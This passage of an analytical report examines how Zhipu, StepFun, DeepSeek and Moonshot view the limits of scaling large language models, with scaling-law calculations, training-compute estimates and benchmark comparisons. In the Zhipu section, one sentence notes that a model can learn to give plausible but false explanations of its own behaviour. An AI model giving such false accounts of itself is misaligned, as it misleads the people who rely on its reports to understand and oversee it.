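In the keynote, Tang compared the development of language models to the way a child learns, first by memorizing and then by reasoning. He then asked what people can do that models still can't. One of his answers was that people merge sight, sound and touch into a single perception, and he wanted models to do the same with different kinds of data. He thought this would let AI carry out long tasks on phones and computers. It could then do a whole job rather than separate tasks, and later move into the physical world.

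His account of memory is more original. Tang added a fourth level, humanity's recorded knowledge, to people's short-term, working and long-term memory. He said that if his own knowledge never got into something like Wikipedia, it would be lost within a century or so and would be mere noise to a future model. This points to a difficulty in Eddie Wu's idea that every interaction will adjust a model's parameters. Much of what a model learns from one user is useless to everyone else, so the model would need a way to separate what to keep for that user from what to add to the knowledge all users share. Tang didn't explain how it would do this.

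He also wanted models to reflect on themselves by criticizing their own work and explaining why they had produced it and what their goals were. He thought they might one day be conscious. He said that experts at the leading laboratories disagree about whether a model can be self-aware, and that he was "somewhat supportive" of the idea. However, a model's explanations of its behaviour are weak evidence of self-awareness, because it can learn to give plausible explanations that are false.

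Finally, Tang called for new architectures that would handle very long contexts and compress knowledge more efficiently. On 8 January, the day Zhipu's shares began trading, he had announced X-Lab, a division created to explore new architectures and "new cognitive paradigms", according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI becomes the world's first public company centered on AGI foundation* (2026).

Zhipu did not mean any of this to replace large models. Tang's first item for 2026 was that the company would probably keep scaling. He clearly thinks scale still helps but is not enough, at least for the money he would spend. He said less about whether AGI needs much larger models than today's.

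In July 2026 Tang announced a "Touch High Plan" to his staff. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan* calls it a pivot towards AGI and away from short-term commercial gains, though the company says it has had one objective since 2019. "Anything short of the summit is failure," Tang wrote. He named four "engines" of future research: long tasks, teams of autonomous agents, self-training in which AI systems learn from one another, and security controls that grow stronger as the models do. He did not list bigger models. He also left out combining the senses, which in January he had called a key priority for the year.

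### Zhang Peng's moving bottleneck

When the founder of Xueqiu asked whether algorithms, data or computation was the biggest bottleneck, Zhang said the answer keeps changing, in what he called "an upward spiral". At first people thought better algorithms would lead straight to AGI. As models grew, they began to worry that the internet did not contain enough data. Researchers made that problem more manageable, and people then worried about computing power. After Nvidia produced more chips, they returned to the algorithms, which learn inefficiently and suffer from catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning can erase old knowledge. Some now thought the transformer itself would need replacing.

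If Zhang is right, adding more of one ingredient helps only until another runs short, so a company that spends all its money on computation will eventually waste some of it. Yang Zhilin also says that one shortage gives way to another, but he calls each solution a new form of scaling. Zhang is more willing to accept that the next solution may be a different kind of model. He also thought DeepSeek's R1, which used no fundamentally new method, had shown the industry that it didn't have to keep scaling blindly.

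Zhang's history mostly describes what people worried about, which may not always have been what was holding AI back. It also fits Zhipu's own situation badly. He speaks of computing power becoming more available, but Knowledge Atlas Technology reported that demand had exceeded supply since February 2026, and in August the company was still referring to persistent global constraints. Computation and algorithms seem to be bottlenecks for Zhipu at the same time.

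### GLM-5.3 as a test of the doubt

In August Zhipu summed up its view of scaling as "Scaling Deep While Scaling Up". Scaling up means larger models, longer contexts and more computing power. Scaling deep means more training after pretraining, especially reinforcement learning on long tasks. Zhipu said it was prioritizing scaling deep for now.

The company supports the choice with a short history of scaling laws. Early laws implied that developers should add parameters much faster than data. The 2022 Chinchilla paper corrected this to about 20 tokens per parameter, and Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size. Zhipu argues that running models now costs more than training them because people use them billions of times a day, so smaller models trained for longer are cheaper overall.

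A rough calculation shows how strong this argument is. Each token takes about three times as much computation in pretraining as in serving users. Serving therefore uses as much computation as pretraining once users have put three times as many tokens through the model as it was trained on, whatever its size. Zhipu trained GLM-5.3-Flash, its cheaper model, on roughly 30 trillion tokens, so serving would overtake pretraining after about 90 trillion. During an anonymous trial in August, the model processed more than 62 trillion tokens in six days, a rate that would reach 90 trillion in about nine days. It would probably take longer, because agents send the same text repeatedly and the system can reuse much of the earlier work, but this hardly changes the conclusion.

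Under the 2022 formula, a model half the size of Chinchilla would need about 1.7 times as much text to reach the same error, but each use would then take half as much compute. A company with heavy traffic therefore has good reason to prefer a smaller model even if scaling works as the formula predicts.

Zhipu also argues that in a mixture-of-experts model, the total number of parameters determines how much the model can memorize, while the number of activated parameters and layers determines how deeply it can reason. Finding a security flaw may require 20 consecutive steps of reasoning, and memorizing more past flaws doesn't help a model that loses track at step 12.

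GLM-5.3 was meant to test this judgement. It has the same architecture and the same number of total and activated parameters as GLM-5.2. Zhipu spent a month adding long tasks and reinforcement learning, and reports that the share of coding tasks the model completed end to end rose by more than 50 percent on its own test. Zhipu calls this close to a controlled experiment, and concludes that scaling is not just about parameters and that post-training currently offers the most room for improvement.

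The experiment supports only the first conclusion. To show that reinforcement learning offers the most room, Zhipu would have to spend the same amount on a larger model, or on more pretraining, and get a smaller gain. It has not published such a comparison. The test also measured performance on long programming tasks, which the extra training targeted. More reinforcement learning is itself a form of scaling, and Lin Junyang had told the January panel that it was still in its early days. Tang had hoped for a new paradigm in 2026, but his company's clearest success of the year came from doing more reinforcement learning, a method it already used.

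GLM-5.3-Flash is better evidence that design can make up for size. It has 320 billion total parameters, slightly fewer than GLM-4.5's 355 billion, and activates only 18 billion for each token. Zhipu says it nevertheless outperforms GLM-5.2 at a tenth of the price. Its new architecture combines two forms of attention that need less computation for long contexts. However, the large training corpus must also have helped the model's performance.

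### Evidence or limited means

Tang's doubts came before most of this evidence. He spoke in January, seven months before GLM-5.3, and his example was GLM-4.5, whose coding improved after reinforcement learning in real environments. That showed that reinforcement learning helped, but not that a larger model would have failed to improve.

Zhipu had limited means. It spent RMB 3.18 billion, or about $450 million, on research and development in 2025, so the one or two billion dollars in Tang's example would have been two to four times its research budget. Zhang admits that "of course we cannot match the big platforms" on computing power, and names algorithms and research as Zhipu's strengths. He also says it is much harder in China than in America to concentrate enough resources in a few companies to succeed by brute force. In the March document where it described the shortage, the company also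 told shareholders that its lasting advantage did not lie in accumulating computing power.

The shortage affects how Zhipu designs its models as well as what it says about them. Zhipu runs its models on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips, whose limited memory makes very long contexts especially difficult. A smaller model is easier to serve on such hardware, so a company in Zhipu's position would probably have chosen a model like GLM-5.3-Flash whatever it believed about AGI.

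But a shortage of chips doesn't force a company to doubt scaling. Moonshot is also short of chips, and it responded by building a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Zhipu's reasons are sound for a company in its position, because spending an extra billion dollars is a bad investment if a month of further training brings a similar gain. Its doubt is best understood as a judgement about how to spend a small budget, and is much weaker evidence about what a laboratory with a hundred times as much computing power should do.

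## StepFun's multimodal route to AGI

StepFun expects AGI to need sight and sound as well as language, whereas DeepSeek treats multimodality mostly as a product feature. StepFun's chief executive, Jiang Daxin, plans to start with separate models for each kind of data and then build models that combine them. After that he wants a single model that both understands and generates, and finally a world model, which predicts how an environment will change. According to 虎嗅, StepFun has kept this roadmap since its founding in 2023, although much of its business has changed.

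### Jiang's reasons for each step

Separate models are the easiest to build because each has its own data and its own measure of success, but information can be lost when they work together. For example, if one model transcribes speech and another answers the transcript, the second never receives the speaker's tone of voice.

At a StepFun event on 21 February 2025, Jiang gave a practical reason for combining them. He said an agent has to perceive the world to understand what its user wants, according to 环球网's *阶跃星辰姜大昕:智能终端Agent将开启AI新纪元*. He named multimodality and "slow thinking" (慢思考), meaning step-by-step reasoning, as the two abilities an agent needs most. In his demonstration, an agent talked with a user and gave reminders suited to the user's surroundings.

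The next step is to put understanding and generation into one model. In an interview that May, reported by zhangxinyue (2025), Jiang called this crucial to building a world model and advancing towards AGI. For example, to show what will happen to a glass sliding towards the edge of a table, a model has to understand the image it is given and generate images of what comes next.

Jiang argues that AI should learn from the world mainly because human data is limited and biased, so a model that relies on it alone cannot surpass human intelligence. gmt8press' *Jiang Daxin, a stepping star, said* (2025) reports that he said this at a conference in Shanghai on 12 September 2025 and added that future agents would learn by interacting with the environment. TMTPOST's *StepAI CEO Predicts Three Major Trends for AI Agents' Future* (2025) reports from the same speech that he expected agents to work longer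 without help and to move from the digital world into the physical one. A world model would help with this because an agent could try an action in simulation before risking it in reality.

Eddie Wu made much the same argument for Alibaba 12 days later. Jiang's version is too strong if it refers to individuals, since a model trained on everyone's writing can already know more than any one person. It is more convincing about things nobody knows yet.

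### The early bet on scale

Jiang was committed to large models before StepFun existed. 虎嗅 reports that in early 2023 he gave Microsoft a ten-page technical paper urging it to develop its own, and that he left after Microsoft chose to keep backing OpenAI. The company's Chinese name, 阶跃, comes from the step function, an early rule for switching an artificial neuron on once its input passes a threshold. The word also suggests a sudden leap, which 虎嗅 connects with the industry's faith in the scaling law, although the 2022 formula describes a smooth curve.

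On 23 March 2024, less than a year after StepFun's founding, Jiang presented a language model with about 100 billion parameters, a multimodal model, and a preview of Step-2, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K2 reached the same parameter count 16 months later. In November 2024, Step-2 ranked first among Chinese models and fifth in the world on LiveBench, a general test of language models.

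StepFun could attempt this partly because it had built its own computing facility. An engineer who joined in 2023 told 虎嗅 that gathering a few thousand chips for one project at a large internet company could take months of negotiation between departments.

### Why understanding and generation are hard to combine

A language model chooses each token from a fixed list of perhaps 100,000, so it can give every candidate a probability. But an image square of 8 by 8 pixels, with 24 bits of colour per pixel, contains 1,536 bits, so there are 2^1536 possible squares, too many for any model to assign each a separate probability.

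The simplest alternative is to predict the colour values directly and penalize the squared error. The best prediction is then the average of everything that might come next:

x̂ = E[x | c]

Here c is what the model has been shown, x is the image that follows, and x̂ is the prediction. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right. The average of the two possible images shows a half-transparent ball on each side, which cannot happen. A language model avoids this problem because it can give "left" and "right" a probability of 50 percent each and then pick one.

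Researchers can get round this by turning images into tokens. A separate network replaces each square with the closest entry in a codebook, and the main model predicts the entries one after another, as it would words. If the codebook has 32,768 entries, each token carries 15 bits, about a hundredth of the original 1,536. Much of the lost information is redundant, but small print and distant faces lose detail. The sequences also become long. A 512-by-512-pixel image takes 4,096 tokens, and one second of video at the same resolution and 24 frames per second takes 98,304 if the network encodes each frame separately.

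Another solution is diffusion, in which a model starts with random noise and removes it in stages until one clear picture remains. A company can attach a diffusion model to a language model, but the picture can reflect only the information that passes between them. If that information is a caption such as "a lamp behind the sofa", it doesn't include how far behind the sofa the lamp was.

Recognizing an image and redrawing it also require a model to keep different information. To recognize a dog, the model should treat the same dog in sunshine and in shade as nearly identical, but to redraw the photograph, it has to preserve the light, the fur and the exact position of each paw. When the two tasks share parameters, improving one may worsen the other.

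The problem can evidently be solved. Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun* describes a study in *Nature* of Emu3, a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute. Emu3 uses only next-token prediction, yet it performed about as well as leading specialized models at both perception and generation, and the same framework could be extended to control robots. This supports Yang Zhilin's view that next-token prediction can do a great deal once tokens can represent everything.

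But a unified model that only matches two specialized ones saves some engineering without adding intelligence. Jiang's route requires the unified model to be more capable than the specialists, either because learning to generate scenes improves its understanding of them or because it can make predictions that neither specialist could. One could test the first possibility by training two models of the same size on the same images, teaching only one to generate, and then asking both to predict what would happen in unfamiliar physical scenes.

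If it worked, the gain could be large, because a model could learn about motion and cause from any video by checking its predictions against the next frame, without people labelling anything. But an agent would still have to act to learn the effects of its own actions, as Jiang implied in his September speech.

### A reported doubt about mathematics

Zhang Xiangyu, StepFun's chief scientist, came from the computer-vision company Megvii and is a co-author of ResNet, an influential design for image-recognition networks. He reportedly said in 2025 that as models trained by next-token prediction grew, they kept gaining knowledge while their mathematical reasoning levelled off or declined. The remark is unconfirmed, as are the cause he proposed and his conclusion about scaling. If accurate, it would matter because StepFun built a trillion-parameter model early and had good reason to hope that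 size would help.

The 2022 formula doesn't rule out such a result, because only a few of the tokens in a written solution determine whether the answer is right. A larger model could get better at predicting the text overall while getting worse at predicting those few tokens.

One possible cause is skipped steps. People who write out mathematics leave out whatever they find obvious, and a model that imitates them more closely may do the same. Suppose a small model solves a problem in 12 short steps and gets each one right 99 percent of the time, so it reaches the correct answer in about 89 percent of attempts. A larger model may be more capable, but if it has learned to compress the work into four harder steps and gets each one right 95 percent of the time, it succeeds in only about 81 percent.

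If that is the explanation, the problem is the training objective, and making models smaller would be the wrong fix. Reinforcement learning rewards a correct answer however many steps it takes, so it could teach the larger model to write out the steps it needs. Researchers could test this by comparing models of several sizes before and after the same reinforcement learning. If the largest model did best afterwards, scale would have been useful all along, but pretraining alone had not shown it. If the decline remained, the doubt about scale would be much more serious.

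A flaw in the comparison could also produce the pattern. For example, the larger models might have had less mathematics in their training data. Choosing between these explanations would require the measurements.

### From a trillion parameters to Step 5

StepFun released 27 models in 14 months, according to slides that one of its product managers, 白宦成 (2025), showed at a Python conference that September. Most handled either understanding or generation. Step-1V was for understanding images and Step-1X for generating them, while Step-1.5V was for understanding video and Step-Video for generating it. The exception was Step-Audio, from February 2025, which the slides describe as combining both. StepFun had therefore reached the third step of its roadmap for sound before images. Speech is probably easier because it contains far less data per second than video.

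Duan Nan (段楠), who had originally led StepFun's work on video generation, left in June 2025 along with several core members of the team, 虎嗅 reports. In May, Jiang had said that few Chinese companies cared as much as StepFun about covering every kind of data.

StepFun released its next flagship, Step 3, in July 2025. DoNews lists several smaller releases over the following months, including a speech-reasoning model and Step3-VL-10B, a ten-billion-parameter model that can run on a user's own device and reason about images.

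The Step 5 preview of 20 September 2026 has 600 billion parameters, of which it activates 27 billion, according to 高 (2026), in *阶跃星辰发布旗舰模型Step 5 Preview*. It has a context window of a million tokens and is meant for agents, especially in software engineering, finance and other professional work. It accepts text and images, but the announcement doesn't mention generating images, so the central problem of the roadmap apparently remained unsolved in the company's main model.

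Step 5 also has fewer total parameters than Step-2 had two and a half years earlier. This doesn't prove that StepFun has stopped believing in scaling. It may have trained Step 5 on much more data, and comparing the two models' compute would require Step-2's activated parameter count. But Moonshot made a very different choice with Kimi K3, which activates almost four times as many parameters per token as Step 5.

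StepFun released the finished model on 1 December. 爱范儿's *阶跃 Step 5 登场，实测后我发现它专治 AI「雷霆大思考」* (2026), a hands-on review, recommends it as an alternative to models that think for too long. The reviewer complains about flagship models that take tens of minutes to answer and run up the bill. For such a user, a model that stops reasoning at the right point is worth more than further test-time scaling.

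### Phones and cars

StepFun was interested in devices well before its present chairman took over. At the February 2025 event, Jiang said that agents on phones and other devices would be the key breakthrough in putting large models to use. That July, the carmaker Geely exhibited jointly with StepFun at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, DoNews reports. In December, StepFun released Step-GUI, a family of models that can operate more than 200 phone apps through the screen. StepFun says its models were in more than 42 million phones from OPPO, Honor, ZTE and other brands by early 2026.

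In January 2026 StepFun announced a funding round and the appointment of Yin Qi as chairman, which made devices half of the company's stated strategy, alongside foundation models. Yin also chairs Qianli Technology, a former motorcycle and car manufacturer that now develops intelligent driving systems. In July StepFun introduced Step Edge, a set of small models for phones and cars. IT之家's *阶跃星辰端侧模型全家桶 Step Edge 登场，面向手机、汽车等终端场景* (2026) lists a base model and separate products for audio, operating a screen and, judging by the name "Gen", generation.

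A day later, the company announced its own phone, with an operating system designed for agents. The phone went on sale in October for 3,999 yuan, or about $560. As a supplier, StepFun had to agree with each manufacturer on what its model could do and which apps it could use. With its own phone, StepFun can make those decisions itself, but it also has to pay for hardware development, sales and repairs while training new models.

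Devices could plausibly help with the AGI plan, because phones and cars have cameras and microphones, and their users give them real tasks. This is the sort of environment from which Jiang wants agents to learn. StepFun's experience with apps is a reason for caution, though. In 2024 it hoped that a chat app and a role-playing app would attract users whose conversations would improve its models, and that better models would attract more users. The role-playing app's staff found that its entertainment chats did little for the models' general ability, and the company shut the app down in September 2025. Phone tasks may provide better training data, because software can often check whether an agent completed a task such as booking a taxi, whereas a long chat doesn't necessarily mean that the model did well.

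*阶跃星辰怎么会这么完美？* (2026), a column 画画 wrote for the Chinese site 钛媒体 two days after the phone was announced, is more skeptical. It points out that a rival phone built around ByteDance's Doubao model was due the same week, and suggests that such a flawless account of the future is a sign of how urgent StepFun's present situation is. The timing does look deliberate, but StepFun could be under pressure and still have a sound plan.

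### Whether the AGI language changed

In 2025 StepFun spoke about AGI often and confidently. Jiang said in February that AGI had been the company's goal since its founding, and in May that the path to it was clearer than ever. The September slides introduced StepFun to programmers as "an AGI start-up".

A year later, Jiang spoke quite differently at an event held by a financial news group. He said that AI models for finance were turning from single applications into shared infrastructure, according to 界面's *阶跃星辰姜大昕* (2026). He talked about engineers who work inside a client's business and turn its procedures into AI systems, and about "service as software", in which the customer buys the finished work. 虎嗅 sees a similar change across the company since Yin became chairman, from emphasizing the "technical route" under Jiang to emphasizing the "commercial closed loop" (商业闭环), a business that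 can pay for itself. Yin had a reason to care about this, because Megvii, which he co-founded, lost more than 10 billion yuan between applying for a stock-market listing in 2021 and withdrawing the application in 2024.

Part of the difference is due to the audience, since a speech on finance is an unlikely place to explain world models. Jiang had also combined AGI and devices in one speech long before Yin's appointment, so the commercial talk did not simply replace the older ambition. But the order of priorities seems to have changed. In May 2025, Jiang insisted that breakthroughs in models must come before commercialization. By October 2026, StepFun was selling a phone while its flagship model, as announced, could interpret images but still not generate them.

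## Is there a ceiling to scaling?

In May 2026 Liang Wenfeng told DeepSeek's investors that the company was still far from the "wall" of scaling, the supposed point beyond which a larger model is no better. He said that people in Silicon Valley who say scaling has reached its end are speaking only for Silicon Valley, and that Chinese companies had never had enough chips to find out. In January Tang Jie had worried that the next improvement might not justify spending another one or two billion dollars. Their views are closer than they sound, because scaling can become very expensive even while larger models keep improving.

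### The figures behind Liang's argument

Liang's figures come from the leaked transcript, which is unreliable on numbers. One passage gives the sizes of future models as 150 billion, 156 billion and 255, but an investor's later question suggests that Liang said 150 to 250 billion. His main figures are somewhat more reliable because he or the investors repeat them.

He said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-class chips, the generation that includes the H100, and that most had arrived in the previous month or two. He said the largest American model activated about 800 billion parameters per token, while the largest Chinese models activated only tens of billions. He estimated that training a model as large as the American one would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips, not counting chips for research. Huawei had offered DeepSeek about 16,000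 chips.

DeepSeek therefore sizes its models according to what its chips can train. Liang said that, with luck, it might start training a model with about 150 billion activated parameters by the end of 2026.

He summed up China's position as one to two years behind the United States with one-twentieth of its computing power. This is more a slogan than a measurement, since moments earlier he had put the gap at 12 months, then at 12 to 18, then at 6 to 12. He didn't say whether the one-twentieth figure covered all of a company's chips or only those used to train one model.

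The 800 billion is the hardest figure to check, because Liang gave no source for it and American companies rarely publish parameter counts. A disclosure from Anthropic allows a rough test. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and often far less. A model with 800 billion activated parameters would reach 10^26 operations after about 21 trillion tokens, or 26 per activated parameter, and companies now usually train on many more. So most of those Claude models probably had fewer activated parameters than Liang's figure, though Anthropic's largest model or another company's might match it.

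DeepSeek's own chips could do more than Liang's comparison suggests. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision normally used for training, and a big training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, 20,000 of them would perform about 6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. So DeepSeek could come fairly close to 10^26 if it used its chips for nothing else for three months.

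Liang more or less acknowledged this when he said that one could force through a very large model but not do enough research beforehand. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes a similar point in 机器之心's account. He thinks a company could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 operations, but he still regards computation as perhaps the most important resource, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. DeepSeek may be held back most by a lack of computation for the hundreds of smaller runs from which researchers learn how to do the big one.

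### Why there can be diminishing returns and no wall

The 2022 scaling law shows how Liang and Tang can both be right. A company that spends its computation as well as possible will add parameters and data in such proportions that 1 percent more of either would reduce the error equally. If one of them helped more, the company could gain by moving computation to it. In the notation of the formula, this means that αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Because computation, C, is proportional to N times D, both penalties then shrink at the same rate:

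reducible error ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the exponent is about −0.15, so twenty times the computation removes about 37 percent of the reducible error. The best use of the extra computation is to train a model 3.9 times as large on 5.2 times as much text.

Suppose a company starts with a reducible error of 0.200, on top of the floor of 1.69, and repeatedly multiplies its computation by 20:

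| Computation | Reducible error | Total loss | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 1.890 | |
| 20 | 0.126 | 1.816 | 0.074 |
| 400 | 0.080 | 1.770 | 0.047 |
| 8,000 | 0.050 | 1.740 | 0.029 |

If Liang's figure of a twentieth is right, a Chinese company might be in the first row and an American one in the second. The next step would lower the loss of the Chinese company's model by 0.074, and the company sees a lack of chips as its only obstacle. The American company's next step would lower its model's loss by 0.047. But if the Chinese company's training run cost $100 million, the American company's cost $2 billion and its next will cost $40 billion. Each extra dollar would then buy about a thirtieth of the improvement it bought in the previous step. An investor could reasonably refuse to pay, even though the model's loss falls in every row.

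If scaling hit a wall, by contrast, the American company would spend the $40 billion and get an improvement of, say, 0.005 where the formula had predicted 0.047. The Chinese company could not learn this from its own experience, because it has never trained a model of that size. So DeepSeek's not having met a wall is not evidence that there isn't one. When an investor questioned him, Liang went further and said, in Momentum Works' translation, that America's level of intelligence showed no ceiling either, but that claim needs evidence from American models.

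The example also assumes the two companies use their computation equally well. An optimizer such as Muon, or better data, can move a company down the table without more chips.

### DeepSeek's scaling study of 2024

DeepSeek tested how far such a curve can be trusted before it became famous. Its paper *DeepSeek LLM*, from January 2024, describes experiments at eight budgets between 10^17 and 3 × 10^20 operations. At each budget the researchers trained about ten models, some large with little data and others small with a lot, to find the best combination. They measured a model's size by M, the number of operations it performs per token, because a parameter count leaves out some of the work. Total computation is then simply M times D, and they found:

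best M ∝ C^0.524, best D ∝ C^0.476

They used the small experiments to predict the error of two much larger models, with 7 billion and 67 billion parameters. The larger model took on the order of a thousand times as much computation as the experiments. Both models' errors were close to the predicted curve. This is good evidence that scale kept helping over that range, and it probably contributed to Liang's confidence.

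The study also found that the best balance between model size and amount of training data depends on the quality of the data. The exponent for model size was 0.450 with an early version of DeepSeek's training text and 0.524 with a cleaner version, which means that with better text, more of any extra computation should go to a larger model. A company with poor data could see disappointing returns from larger models and mistake them for a limit to scaling.

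These results are now mainly of historical interest. Training the 67-billion-parameter model took about 8 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of 10^26, and the curve described only prediction error.

### What a lower error is worth

The scaling law doesn't show how much more useful a model becomes when its reducible error falls by 37 percent. Suppose an agent's mistakes fell in the same proportion, from 1 percent of steps to 0.63 percent. Its chance of completing 200 steps without a mistake would rise from 13 to 28 percent, so it would finish about twice as many tasks of that length. But if its mistakes came from missing information, such as not knowing who Xiao Wang is, it might finish no more tasks than before.

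Figures that American companies published in late 2026 show how weak the connection can be. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so one can compare it with a model's ability after all its training. The scores below, reported by 机器之心, come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number.

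| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 is clearly the best predictor of the four but ranks third in ability. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

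Pretraining still matters. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, and Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But a company that looks only at its loss curve could conclude that progress has stopped while its models are still improving quickly.

### Has Silicon Valley hit a wall?

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of its own code kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyse the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Anthropic's loss, which it measures on a different scale, fell from 0.279 in early 2025 to 0.250 in April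 2026 and to 0.225 in an unreleased model that November.

This is almost the opposite of a wall, so Liang was right to doubt that the limit was near, and the talk he attributed to Silicon Valley looks mistaken. But the curves plot loss against time, and a test of scaling would have to plot it against computation. Kaplan thinks better algorithms have contributed so much that total training computation is now a poor guide to a model's ability. If he is right, American companies have kept improving partly through methods that a company with fewer chips could also use. That is encouraging for DeepSeek, but it weakens Liang's view that every difference from the United States is due to computing power.

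Models are also doing longer tasks. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer and more open-ended tasks to the measurement. They found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

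One serious argument for diminishing returns is that reinforcement learning may have driven this growth with little added computation because it started so small. Early in 2026, an essay called *METR Time Horizons* put the growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computation. If reinforcement learning uses 1 percent of a company's computation, the company can give it 50 times as much while increasing the total by only half. The next fifty-fold increase would multiply the total by about 17. The November results don't refute the forecast, because growth can stay exponential at a slower rate, and the forecast period has another year left.

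METR also examined Anthropic's research from the inside. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's conclusion that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, with no sign of strong diminishing returns. METR thinks most of the acceleration probably comes from AI's help with the research, which again is a different cause from larger models.

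The gains are uneven, so a ceiling might appear in some abilities before others. Epoch AI, a research organization, finds acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a machine can check the answers. Judgement has improved less. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. If the unconfirmed remark by StepFun's Zhang Xiangyu is true, mathematical reasoning levelled off as models grew, but reinforcement learning has since improved it far beyond that point.

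### What Moonshot gained from Kimi K3

Kimi K3 had 104.2 billion activated parameters, already more than the tens of billions Liang had described two months earlier. The commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) credits K3 with cutting the lag behind the best closed models from more than a year to about four months.

How much of that came from size is uncertain. If Moonshot trained K3 on as many tokens as K2, the larger size required about 3.3 times the computation. Moonshot estimates that K3 is also 2.5 times as efficient, which would make its training equivalent to about eight times K2's computation. That would remove about 27 percent of the reducible error according to the 2022 exponents, and size would account for slightly more than half of the gain. But the token count is an assumption, and Moonshot itself emphasizes the new architecture and optimizer.

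The company was partly answering the accusation that Chinese models owe their progress to distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers. 佘 argues that the accusation is false because Kimi K3.1 Pro improved after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. This argument is not conclusive, since Moonshot could have collected such answers earlier. If distillation did contribute, K3's results are even weaker evidence about the value of size.

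Moonshot improved on K3 in about three months through extra training, without adding parameters. The new model, K3.1 Pro, scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 44 for K3, according to Schock (2026) in *Aufholjagd: Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle*. That put it ahead of GPT-6 Astra and three points behind Claude Opus 5.5, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. But the extra training may have worked so well because K3 was already very large, and a smaller model might have gained less from it.

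### How far behind Chinese models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models trail closed ones by taking each open model's score on the day its weights became public and finding when a public closed model had first reached that score. K3 was 95 days behind and K3.1 Pro was 64. If computing power determined everything, a company with a twentieth of it should have been much further behind. By 3 December K3.1 Pro's delay had grown to 93 days, only because time had passed without a better open model. K3.1 Pro had 337 points on the index Raschka used, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2.

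Other measurements give a larger gap. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026, or about 8 points on its capabilities index, which is similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the delay at four to six months on public test questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, even by accident, so the private figure is probably the better guide to how the models do on unfamiliar work.

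Raschka adds that American companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private. By November, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2. The full gap is therefore longer than 93 days, but even a ten-month gap would be shorter than Liang's "one to two years".

Computing power could matter a great deal even if the delay is short, because the leader has already shown followers which methods work and paid for the experiments that failed. But comparing Amazon with Moonshot counts against Liang's claim that all the differences come from resources. Amazon has far more chips than Moonshot, yet Raschka puts its Ergo model, whose weights it published on 1 December, 175 days behind the frontier at release. Amazon may not have put its best effort into a model it was giving away, but its chips were evidently not enough to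 overtake Moonshot.

### Separating size from everything else

A new model usually has more parameters, better data, a newer architecture and more reinforcement learning than its predecessor. When it scores higher, nobody outside the company can tell how much each change contributed.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tries to separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of what comes after it. He studied 19 open-weight reasoning models with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured each base model's perplexity, which is another way of expressing its loss, on text too recent for any of the models to have seen. He then fitted the models' scores on the Epoch index to the logarithm of perplexity and the release date. Among models that predicted text equally well, later ones scored 6.9 points higher per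 year. The best open-weight models as a group were improving by 13.3 points per year, so the models would have improved about 52 percent as fast without any progress in predicting text, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent.

The other half includes the effect of size along with any improvements in data, architecture or optimizer, which also help base models predict text better. If all of these contributed, size accounted for less than half of recent progress among these models. The largest had a trillion parameters, so the result does not cover K3, and Ivanov doubts that it carries over directly to closed models.

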